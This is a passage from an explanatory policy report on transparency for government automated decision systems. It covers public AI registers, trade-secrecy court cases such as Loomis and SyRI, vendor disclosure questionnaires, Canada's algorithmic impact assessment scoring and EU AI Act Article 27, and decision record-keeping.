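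But under the third condition, a police force could apparently leave out a patrol map that uses only the places and times of crimes, because the map uses no personal information about the people who live there. A company's notice has to describe kinds of decisions, but the company doesn't have to name the program, publish error rates or tell a rejected applicant that software ranked her. The amendments also create no general right to have a person review the decision.

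Even this would improve on what Australians could find out before. In October 2025 the OAIC searched the websites and published statements of 23 agencies that the law authorised to use automated decision-making. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that 17 of them (74%) could not be identified from public information as using it, and that none had published a policy on it. Some of the 17 may never have used their authority, but neither the OAIC nor a citizen could determine that from the agencies' websites. Holding Redlich, another law firm, points out that the government's existing transparency statements concern AI, while the OAIC's advice on publication covers every type of automated decision. An agency could therefore comply with the AI policy and still leave out an old rule-based system.

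### What a register entry needs to hold

To learn about a system from a privacy policy, people must already know which organisation's policy to read. A register lists the systems of an organisation or a whole government in one public place. In 2018, AI Now proposed that agencies begin an impact assessment by notifying the public of their systems. In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish registers.

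A useful entry from the benefits office might read as follows. Since March 2025, the claims unit has used a statistical score from a named company to choose 1,000 of 10,000 yearly claims for investigation. The score uses declared income, household size and past corrections. An investigator reads each flagged claim before any payment stops. Last year, 700 of the 1,000 investigations found no serious error, and the office investigated about 6% of sound claims from group A and 13% from group B. The entry would also give the legal basis, links to the impact assessment and latest audit, an address for challenges, and the date of the last change.

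A claimant reading the entry mostly needs to know that the score exists and where to complain. A journalist would look first at the 6% and 13%, and an auditor would want to know which version of the model produced them. An entry with only a name and a sentence about "supporting caseworkers" would meet the requirements of many registers but be useless to all three readers.

Blank fields also need an explanation. A missing error rate may mean that nobody tested the system, that the vendor refused to hand over the result, or that an official forgot to fill in the form. Peljto and colleagues report that Soizic Pénicaud and the Spanish group IA Ciudadana surveyed 34 registers in the EU and recommended that public bodies justify missing information. Peljto and colleagues also found that neither the Dutch national standard nor the Eurocities standard, developed by a network of European cities, has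 a field for attaching a model card or a datasheet. Officials could add one with little effort, giving specialists the technical details without burdening other readers.

### What registers hold in practice

Das and Guha (2026) made the widest comparison, in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. They searched for national and international registers in June and July 2026 and collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They reduced the registers' templates to 23 common fields, then checked which of these each template included and how often officials had filled them in.

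Every template had fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation, and most had fields for a description and a status such as "pilot" or "in use". Fields that would help someone challenge a decision were rare. Das and Guha found a field for risks only in the Dutch and American registers, one for the legal basis only in the French and Dutch, and one for outside evaluation only in the French and American. Only the American inventory had a field for appeals.

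A template with many fields did not guarantee that agencies filled them in. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies had completed only 54.9% of the entries. Argentina's had five fields, all filled in. The American inventory also accounted for 3,611 of the 8,368 records, so totals for the whole collection largely reflect American reporting habits.

Das and Guha also checked whether two lists for the same country contained the same systems. The Dutch national register had 1,507 records and an EU-wide catalogue had 168 for the Netherlands, but they could match only nine. For the United Kingdom, they matched six out of more than 130 in each list. They confirmed the matches by hand, but differences in naming must have hidden others, so the true overlap is higher. Even so, a register is not a reliable count of the systems a government runs.

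Britain's list comes from the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that the government launched in 2021 and made mandatory for central departments in 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or deal directly with the public. That definition is broad enough to include a patrol map, although the mandate does not bind local police forces. Each record has a short description for general readers and a longer technical part. Compliance was slow, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. Das and Guha counted 133 British records in mid-2026. Their comparison probably underrates the standard, because they do not credit Britain with the ATRS template's sections on risks and appeals. They may have worked from the summary data attached to each record.

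Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, counting what the fields contained and coding the descriptions for what they revealed about data, procedures and staff judgement. The entries came from 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. Staff were the intended users of 86.3% of the systems. About a fifth of the systems used personal information, and the entries for another quarter did not specify the data. Officials wrote a lot about efficiency but rarely explained how staff learned to use a system or what they did when it was wrong. For example, one border agency tool uses 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers, but its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags.

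The researchers read this as a way of presenting AI as reliable equipment instead of as decisions people might contest. That reading fits the text, but their method cannot show whether officials meant to hide anything or just answered the form's questions. The register does not list Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications and that lawyers and applicants have criticised for years. Das and colleagues leave open whether the department excluded it or listed it under another name. Canada's immigration department has described Chinook as an Excel-based tool without AI, which would put it outside an AI register however much it affects applicants. If that is why it is missing, defining coverage by technique excluded one of the systems the public most wanted to find.

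Germany has no comprehensive federal register. Peljto and colleagues assessed two existing platforms using checklists based on a 2025 proposal for a national register. They marked each item "yes", "no", "partially" or, if an outsider could not verify it, "no access". The federal administration's platform, which agencies join voluntarily, listed 115 active systems in May 2026 and 205 others that agencies were planning or retiring. Its fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system the researchers analysed, and nobody had published a reason. The other platform lists 1,305 projects, mainly from research and industry, and gives no information on risk. It was never meant to be a register of government decisions, so its failures on the checklist mean less. The checklist also counts a missing agency logo the same as a missing assessment of fundamental rights, so the individual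 items matter more than the totals.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of the 135 countries it covered, or about 24, required disclosure of government algorithmic systems. Researchers in each country looked for laws, policies and evidence of action dated between November 2023 and September 2025. The 18% was the lowest figure for any policy area in the index, while 58% of countries had some framework on AI transparency and explainability in general. Governments seem more willing to write transparency rules for AI than to list their own systems. The 18% counts countries with written rules, so it includes countries whose agencies ignore them and leaves out those without a rule whose agencies publish voluntarily. Colombia, one of the report's good examples, issued its directive on the last day of the study period.

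The best evidence on whether registers are used comes from the Netherlands. Peljto and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Oversight bodies and campaign groups told her the information was of limited use. But she also found that filling in the form made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what law allowed it. This is valuable, but it is different from letting outsiders hold an agency to account, and it depends on officials registering the contentious systems. Cath and Jansen complained that Amsterdam and Helsinki had begun their registers with largely harmless uses and left out welfare fraud and predictive policing.

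### Trade secrets, gaming and privacy

Deployers and vendors give three main reasons for withholding details: competitors could copy the product, people could manipulate their answers to get a better result, and the records behind a model contain private information about others. Each reason can justify withholding something, but much depends on what the organisation wants to withhold and from whom.

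Trade secrecy protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how this protection affected a defendant's sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The report to the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, which made the COMPAS software, treated the way it weighed the facts about him as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not contest the accuracy of a calculation he was not allowed to see.

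The court ruled against him in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports containing the score to carry written warnings. The warnings include that the company has kept the weights secret and that some studies suggest the scores treat minority defendants more harshly. The section on auditing covers this dispute about accuracy. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, because neither side's lawyers could answer the judges' questions about how it worked.

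Checking the inputs is less useful than the court supposed. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment after the board denied him parole. He could not show how much the mistake mattered because he did not know how much weight COMPAS gave that answer.

In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the Houston teachers' due process claim to go to trial, a better result than Loomis got. Their school district used scores from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The teachers' union wanted enough information to recalculate the scores, but SAS treated its code and equations as trade secrets. The district admitted that it did not check the results itself. It had told teachers that it would not correct an individual mistake promptly, because rerunning the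 analysis would be expensive and could change everyone else's score. The judge held that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if an agency bases dismissals on a secret calculation that people cannot check, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district settled in October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that remained unverifiable. The case ended before trial and binds no other court, but its reasoning rightly restricts the district's use of the scores rather than SAS's right to keep its method secret. In Wisconsin, Northpointe also kept its secret, but Loomis stayed in prison. The legal difference was that his score was one of several considerations, which is a weak distinction if nobody can tell how much a high score influenced the sentencing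 judge.

Under a 2014 law, Dutch authorities could use a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and debts, and identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. They used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government did not publish the risk model or its indicators because it thought citizens could then adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It also did not have to tell people that the system had processed their data. A coalition of civil-society groups, later joined by the trade union federation FNV, sued to stop SyRI.

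In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found that the law was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify such a serious intrusion. The two sides disagreed about whether SyRI used complex learned models or simple decision rules. The court could not settle this or rule out discrimination because the government had not supplied verifiable information. This secrecy weakened the government's defence, and the government did not appeal.

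The judgment does not settle the argument that disclosure helps people game the system. If the benefits office announced that it never investigates claims with fewer than two changes of address, dishonest claimants could avoid investigation by reporting at most one. But the argument applies only to information someone could act on. Claimants cannot change their age to lower a score, and if an income check leads them to report their income correctly, that is what the office wants. Knowing that the office investigates 13% of honest claimants in group B would not help anyone cheat. An office can reasonably keep exact thresholds from the public, show them to a court or auditor, and publish its error rates. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems has a closed section for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Secrecy makes sense for some technical details, but the closed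 section also hides the existence of systems from people with a great deal at stake.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish the claimants' files used to train a model. It can also justify leaving out results for very small groups, where a reader might recognise someone. It doesn't justify withholding the list of inputs or the totals, or denying people access to their own records. In the SyRI case, the right to privacy supported disclosure, because the authorities were combining people's data without telling them.

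Courts in Europe have started to treat who may see a trade secret as a separate question from whether anyone may see it. In a 2025 credit scoring case, discussed in the section on explanations, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Secrecy claims are only one obstacle to public disclosure. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 public-records requests to agencies in 23 American states about six prediction programs used in criminal justice, child welfare and schools. They asked for records showing what each program predicted, what data it used and how it had been tested. Some agencies did not answer or said they had no relevant records, and some courts cited their agreements with the foundation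 that had supplied a pretrial risk score as a reason to withhold records. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both the model and a substantial account of how it was built. The county had commissioned its child-welfare tool from university researchers and documented the work.

Brauneis and Goodman concluded that the biggest obstacle to disclosure was that most agencies had never created or obtained the records. An agency that did not ask for a validation study when it bought the software, for example, has none to release under a freedom of information law. They also found that agencies and vendors claimed trade secrecy too broadly, but considered this a lesser obstacle.

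### What buyers can ask of vendors

An agency has the most leverage before it signs a contract, so many American local governments now send vendors a questionnaire. The GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public-sector members, uses a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions and publishes completed ones in a searchable list. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

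Officials can learn what a product is for. Sixteen of the 39 vendors got the top score for describing the intended use and its limits. Twenty-two got the lowest score for describing their training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results, including 18 that named a measure but gave no number. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. No vendor reported results on a public dataset that a buyer could use for comparison.

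The interviews suggest why. Vendors saw the FactSheet partly as advertising, since the coalition's public list works as a marketplace. They also feared that competitors would use public-records laws to get anything they wrote down. Some could not have answered fully because they had built their product on another company's language model and knew little about its training data. This is the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues described, and here it limits what officials can learn when choosing a product. Some officials did not want technical detail anyway. One wanted to hear how the product solved the problem and did not care about the programming.

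The sample is small and comes from vendors that chose to take part. The researchers also volunteered with the coalition while studying it. Other vendors might disclose even less. Kuehnert and colleagues advise officials to treat a FactSheet as the start of a conversation and to rely on pilots, independent audits and their own tests for evidence of quality. Even an entry such as "a mandatory human review process" gives a buyer something to ask about. The researchers also advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone.

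A contract can turn those questions into obligations. Brauneis and Goodman urged agencies to require vendors to hand over records of how they had designed and validated a model, and AI Now (2018) called on vendors to waive secrecy claims that would prevent an audit. For the benefits office, the terms might be:

- The vendor states what the model predicts, which inputs it uses and where the training data came from.
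- The vendor waives any secrecy claim over test methods and results, so that the office can publish them.
- The office, its auditors and any court-appointed expert may test the system and, under a duty of confidentiality, inspect the code.
- The vendor reports significant changes and obtains matching terms from its own suppliers.

These terms keep the source code from competitors. Amsterdam's standard purchasing clauses of 2020 similarly have the vendor supply the information the city needs to explain a decision to residents, while more sensitive technical material is open to inspection under confidentiality. This division also addresses part of the vendors' complaint to Kuehnert and colleagues, because vendors would know in advance which answers the public will see. It works only where public-records law lets the agency withhold the confidential material.

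Legislators can impose such terms on everyone, which spares small agencies from negotiating with large suppliers. Idaho did so in 2019 for the scores that courts use in pretrial release decisions. Its law opens the data and records used to build and validate a tool to public inspection, lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores, and bars anyone from invoking trade secrecy to block discovery in a criminal case. Loomis could have learned much more about his score under such a law, although Idaho's covers only pretrial tools and his score was used at sentencing.

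A vendor cannot disclose information it does not have, even if the contract requires it. When a product is built on another company's model, the agency will often learn more by testing the product than by asking again about training data. Before buying a system, the benefits office could run it on past claims and compare the flags with the known errors. It would need a random sample of claims that staff had checked in full, because the office has otherwise verified only the claims it found suspicious enough to investigate.

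## Assessing the impact before a system is used

A benefits office can run a vendor's software on past claims to see how often its scores are wrong. The office still has to work out how a wrong score would affect a claimant, which claimants would receive most of the wrong scores, and whether it needs a score at all. An impact assessment is a written study of these questions that an organization completes before using a system and updates later.

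### A model from environmental law

The idea comes from the National Environmental Policy Act, in force in the United States since 1970. Before a federal agency builds a dam or approves a pipeline, it has to study the likely effects, compare alternatives, publish its findings and respond to comments. The agency may still choose the most damaging option after completing these steps. Opponents can sue over a poor study, and a court can hold up the project until the agency does a better one. Such lawsuits became less of a threat in 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies more leeway over what a study has to cover.

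Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) adapted this process to automated decisions in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, written for AI Now. They concede that environmental statements have not solved environmental degradation, but say the statements have made agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informed the public.

Their process starts before the agency acquires a system, while it can still walk away. It covers gifts and grants as well as purchases. The data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council, and the mayor's office let the agreement lapse after journalists reported on it in 2018. During the review, the agency publishes four things in a fixed order:

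- its definition of an automated decision system, which it publishes even if it believes it has no such systems, so that the public can object if the definition leaves too much out
- a description of each system it uses or plans to use, including its purpose, reach, internal rules and timetable
- a self-assessment of possible inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, with plans for dealing with them, detailed enough for experts and with a plain summary for everyone else
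- a plan for giving outside researchers access to the system once it is running

The public then comments on each part separately or on everything together. People who think the agency has hidden a system, accepted a vendor's sweeping secrecy claims or missed a serious problem can take their complaint to an oversight body or a court. Reisman and colleagues want these challenges to be able to prevent an agency from using a system. They suggest that agencies renew each assessment regularly, such as every two years, with new periods for comment and challenge. An agency that had changed nothing important could make minimal updates.

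Suppose the benefits office had followed these steps and reported in its self-assessment only that the score finds the same share of serious errors in each group. A claimants' association could ask what share of sound claims the office would investigate in each group. The office would then have to disclose the difference between the groups before signing a contract, or justify its refusal to an oversight body.

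In this design, the agency writes the assessment, but others can dispute whether it is good enough. Its weakness is that it relies on people having the time and money to read the assessment. Few benefit claimants would have time to read a technical document about software that a benefits office might buy, so most comments would probably come from vendors, unions and established campaign groups. Reisman and colleagues also list funding as a challenge for research access.

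### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government was already writing its own rules when AI Now published this proposal. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, officials began drafting the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in October 2017 and launched it in March 2019. New systems have had to comply since April 2020.

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits, and it exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department significantly modifies them. It applies to software that only assists an official, and it covers scores about clients. It also counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as a decision, so a Canadian benefits office would have to comply.

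The directive exempts software that only automates a calculation or applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age. A scheme like Robodebt should not qualify, though a department might argue that it does. Its income averaging replaced an official's judgement about what a person had earned, and the directive covers systems that replace judgement.

In Canada, a department fills in an online questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and must publish the second version. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the version current in May 2026 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps a department takes to reduce it. Answers carry points, and a sample question in *aia eia js*, a set of notes on an older copy of the tool's code, gives three points for "yes" and none for "no".

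The risk points add up to a raw score of at most 169, and the mitigation points to at most 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more), its raw score is reduced by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% up.

The level determines what the department has to do next. These are the main requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The deputy head is a department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

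| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever clients use the service | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation, published | Individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
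| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. Its earlier draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed requiring a notice at every level and approval by an assistant deputy minister for systems at Levels I and II. It also proposed that departments record complaints and staff overrides of the system. The government says the final amendments increase transparency, strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing, so the 2023 requirements are probably best read as a minimum.

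### Scoring the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office is a Canadian department and gives the answers below. The questions come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) and the maximums from the current tool. The points awarded are hypothetical.

| Area | Main answers | Assumed points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Serves disadvantaged groups; could attract fraudsters | 12 | 22 |
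| System | An outside company built and configured it | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Trade secret; learned from patterns in data | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | Concerns social assistance | 6 | 8 |
| Impact | Supports an officer; effects likely reversible but can last months | 23 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information from several sources | 26 | 55 |
| Total | | 84 | 169 |

The raw score is 84 out of 169, or 49.7%, which puts the system in Level II. The office has 60 of the 77 mitigation points, or 78%, so it gets no deduction.

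One question is whether any group of clients will experience the most significant negative impacts. The office has never compared its results for groups A and B. Under the tool's instructions, a department that does not know an answer selects the option with the lowest score, so the office answers "no" and receives no points. It then runs the comparison, finds that it would investigate sound claims from group B about twice as often as those from group A, and changes its answer to "yes". If that answer is worth three points, the raw score rises to 87, or 51.5%, and the system moves to Level III. A person must now make the final decision, and the deputy head must approve the launch.

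The office can return to Level II without changing the software or closing the gap between the groups. If it set up a way for staff to give feedback on the system, it might earn two more mitigation points, for a total of 62. That total would qualify it for the 15% deduction, which would lower its score from 87 to about 74, or 44%.

Most systems will not score so close to a boundary, but the tool's instruction about unknown answers favors offices that know less about their systems, whatever the total. The office in this example raised its own score by running a test it should have run anyway.

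Another problem follows from the published maximums alone, without the assumed points. The questions about the decision and its impact are worth at most 60 points together, or 36% of the total, while the questions about data are worth up to 55. A system with the worst possible answers on the decision and its impact, and no points elsewhere, would be in Level II. Severe effects on people are therefore not enough to put a system in Level III, and a scheme as simple as Robodebt could do great damage with a modest score. It would be better to place any system with a "very high" impact on someone's rights or income at Level III or higher.

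### What Canada left out

Canada's process has no public comment period. A department has to state whether it consulted the clients the system will affect most, but it can answer "no" and explain why. The consultation questions together are worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67, or 87% of the total, and qualify for the full deduction.

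The public also has no right to challenge an assessment. Someone who is refused a benefit can use any available appeal against that refusal, but the directive provides no way to argue that the department scored its system wrongly or should not launch it. The directive is a government policy, not a statute, and the penalties for breaking it are internal.

The government can let outside parties examine a vendor's software when it considers this necessary, but researchers have no guaranteed access. Peer review is the nearest substitute for such access. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers start by checking the department's answers against the evidence. If they find a discrepancy that could require a new assessment, they pause the review until the department has dealt with it. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience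 and must disclose conflicts of interest, including payment for the review.

The review is a useful check on the scoring. Under AI Now's proposal, the only comparable check before launch was whatever the public noticed. But the department chooses the reviewers, can publish a summary instead of the full report if it gives a justification, and does not have to publish its response to the findings.

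### How the directive has worked

Departments have used the questionnaire for consequential systems. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) mentions assessments by the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Outsiders cannot work out a compliance rate by counting published assessments, because they cannot easily tell how many systems need one. Canada's AI register lists 409 systems, but many probably do not support decisions about individuals, and older systems may be exempt.

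Some people outside government read the results. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published an account of an immigration and refugee lawyer who uses them to understand how software affects clients' cases, including whether clients can work or have to live apart from their spouses. This is only one lawyer, but lawyers can use the published results to raise questions with a department or in court.

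The scores are easy to misread because a project with a higher raw score can be assigned a lower impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a project to reduce a backlog in employment insurance give a raw score of 27 and Level II. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a second employment insurance project give a raw score of 30 but only Level I, at which the directive required no notice or peer review.

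This is probably because the maximum score had changed. In an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool, the maximum was 126, so a score of 30 came to 24%. A score of 27 could have reached Level II only if the maximum was below 108. Adding questions can therefore lower a system's level even if its effects on people stay the same. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that such scores can create risks through error or misinterpretation, especially when documentation is poor.

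The government has revised the rules repeatedly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) planned a review every six months, which the 2023 text changed to every two years. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive did not properly consider whether a department had good reasons to automate. The 2023 amendments came with new questions about those reasons and new rules on bias testing, explanation and peer review.

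The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) invited feedback on further changes. The accompanying draft would have the Secretariat monitor how departments carry out the directive and publish an annual summary of their reporting. The 2023 text assigns it neither task. Officials deserve credit for finding these gaps, but a proposal to start monitoring five years after launch suggests that earlier checks were not systematic.

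### The assessor grades itself

The main criticism of impact assessments is that the organisation with the most to gain from a system also judges its risks. Canada's design makes this worse, because a department that underrates its system as Level I, the lowest level, also avoids peer review.

Even an honest assessor can end up filling in forms just to complete them. Reisman and colleagues feared that without oversight an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". The legal scholar Andrew Selbst developed this argument for companies in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He wants assessments to make developers consider harm while they can still change the design, which requires sincere cooperation. But companies are used to treating legal duties as a matter of avoiding liability, and he expects many to do the same here. A compliance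 team could then write a thorough document that has no influence on the engineers.

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and their co-authors raise a more basic objection to how assessments define an "impact". They argue that an impact is whatever an institution has agreed to measure, which can be a poor guide to the harm people actually experience. If the benefits office measured how many payments it stops by mistake, it would miss the claimant who keeps her payments but loses shifts to attend interviews, or the one who is too frightened to claim again.

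The choice of assessor matters for the same reason. The Canadian questionnaire uses a scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" to rate a decision's effect on a person's economic interests. An official may reasonably choose "moderate" for a three-month investigation, but a claimant who fell behind on her rent during those months would probably choose differently. *Assembling Accountability*, a report by the same group of researchers, raises the questions of who gains power from an assessment and how to represent different kinds of expertise in it.

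Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, regard assessments as social constructions that can take different forms, so people can deliberate about what each one should measure instead of relying on a universal form. The diagnosis is persuasive, but assessments without fixed questions are difficult to administer. A department can avoid embarrassing questions, and nobody can compare its answers with another department's. A sensible compromise would keep a standard questionnaire and let affected people add harms that the department must then investigate.

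### Whether assessment builds competence

Defenders reply that an assessment can be worthwhile even if few outsiders read it, because staff learn from doing the work. Reisman and colleagues expect officials who have assessed one system to write better tenders and budgets for the next. Nieuwenhuizen found a similar effect among Dutch civil servants who filled in register entries. Selbst has doubts about assessments but still supports them. He argues that even if a company changes nothing, regulators can learn what to require later from its records of what it tested and why it chose a design.

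Environmental law offers qualified support for this. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor argued that environmental specialists inside American agencies gained influence partly because outside groups could challenge a poor study in court, so colleagues who ignored the specialists risked losing the project. Canada has asked its officials to acquire the same kind of expertise without giving anyone outside government that power. Some officials will learn a great deal anyway, but they will have little leverage if they want to delay a project the minister favours.

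An assessment is also a prediction, even when its author is competent. Amsterdam studied its welfare-fraud model at length before testing it in a live pilot, which showed that problems remained, as a later section describes.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a similar assessment, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. As adopted in 2024, Article 27 covers most kinds of high-risk system, as classed by the Act, when public bodies or private organisations providing public services use them. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A bank scoring loan applicants therefore has to complete an assessment, but an ordinary private employer ranking job applicants does not, even though the Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. The benefits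 office would probably be covered if its score counts as AI.

Before first using the system, the deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected, and the specific harms they may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain

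The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises products under the Act, but does not need the authority's approval. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in the EU database, part of which is closed to the public. The section on enforcement covers when these duties begin.

| | AI Now's proposal | Canada's directive | Article 27 |
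|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Public agencies | About 97 federal institutions | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers |
| When | Before acquisition, then for example every two years | Start of design, before launch, then on a schedule | Before first use, then when the facts change |
| Public comment | Required | Not required | Not required |
| What the public sees | The whole assessment | Final results | A summary, for public authorities |
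| Outside check | Public, researchers, oversight body or court | Peer reviewers chosen by the department, from Level II | Regulator receives the results |
| Approval before launch | None, but a challenge could stop use | Deputy head or Treasury Board, at Levels III and IV | None |

Article 27 does not use a points system, so a deployer cannot offset a serious harm with good paperwork, as the benefits office did in the Canadian example. It also sets no level at which an expert must check the work or a senior official must approve it. The EU's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire to simplify the task, but the template could bring back the checklist problem if deployers fill it in with standard phrases.

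The Act also lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the vendor, in similar cases. This saves a small town from repeating work that another town has already done. But a vendor cannot know how a particular office treats people after the system flags them. If the benefits office copied the vendor's assessment, it would leave out that part of the process.

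## Keeping records that outsiders can check

Suppose the benefits office flags a claim in March and the claimant appeals in September. By then the vendor has replaced the model, and the tax office has corrected the income record used to score her claim. The reviewer runs her claim through the current software and gets a low score. The new score doesn't show whether the old model was faulty, the income record caused the flag, or an investigator picked her claim for some other reason. The reviewer can cancel the investigation as a precaution, but cannot find out what went wrong or who else was affected.

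*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) borrows its approach from English administrative law. A judge reviewing an official's decision mostly asks whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and got the facts right, rather than whether the outcome was right. A court can ask the same about a scoring system without following the model's arithmetic, by examining which inputs the designers chose, what data they trained the model on and what information the system received about the claimant. Cobbe, Lee and Singh call a system reviewable if the people responsible for it keep the records such an inquiry needs, from the decision to commission the system through to its effects on people and any later investigation.

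### What to keep

For a single decision, the benefits office would need roughly the following.

| Record | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input data, as the system received it | Monthly income of 1,400, sent by the tax office on 3 March | Whether the facts were right |
| Version of the model and rules | Model 4.2; investigate the 1,000 highest scores | Whether the office used the system it had approved |
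| Threshold | 0.78, the score of the thousandth claim | How close the decision was |
| Output | 0.81 | Whether the same inputs give the same score again |
| What the investigator saw | A red flag, with no score or reasons | Whether the investigator had grounds to disagree |
| What the investigator did, and when | Stopped the payment 40 seconds after opening the file | Whether anyone considered the claim |

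The office also needs records about the system as a whole, including where the training data came from, which tests the developers ran, how they defined fairness, and who approved each change and when. Cobbe and colleagues add the contract, the reasons for automating, staff training and the results of earlier audits. They want deployers to record what staff actually do, because daily practice often departs from the manual.

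They recommend keeping records that are accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and understandable to whoever may demand an account, rather than keeping everything. A huge archive of personal data is a risk to the people in it, and a reviewer may not find the one useful page.

Even a complete log shows only what the system received. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that should have a fraud score of 0.85 but gets 0.62 because the customer's recent transactions have not yet reached the system. The bank lets the payment through, and the log looks just like that of a harmless payment. To find the error, someone has to compare the inputs with the records at their source, so the log should show where each input came from and when it arrived.

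### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

In 2018 and 2019, researchers proposed three standard documents for recording facts about a system:

- Datasheets for datasets, by Timnit Gebru and co-authors, are for developers deciding whether to train a model on someone else's data. The dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it, and how they distribute and maintain it.
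- Model cards, by Margaret Mitchell and co-authors, are for people considering a finished model. Its developers describe its intended uses, the training and test data, its performance for different groups, ethical concerns and known weaknesses.
- FactSheets, by Matthew Arnold and colleagues at IBM, are for customers of an AI service who cannot inspect the model. The supplier declares what the service is for, how it performed in tests and what it has done about safety and security.

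The benefits office could learn from a datasheet that the vendor had trained its model only on claims that staff already found suspicious. It could find the error rates for groups A and B in a model card. But these documents don't record what happened to a particular claimant in March, so they cannot replace the log.

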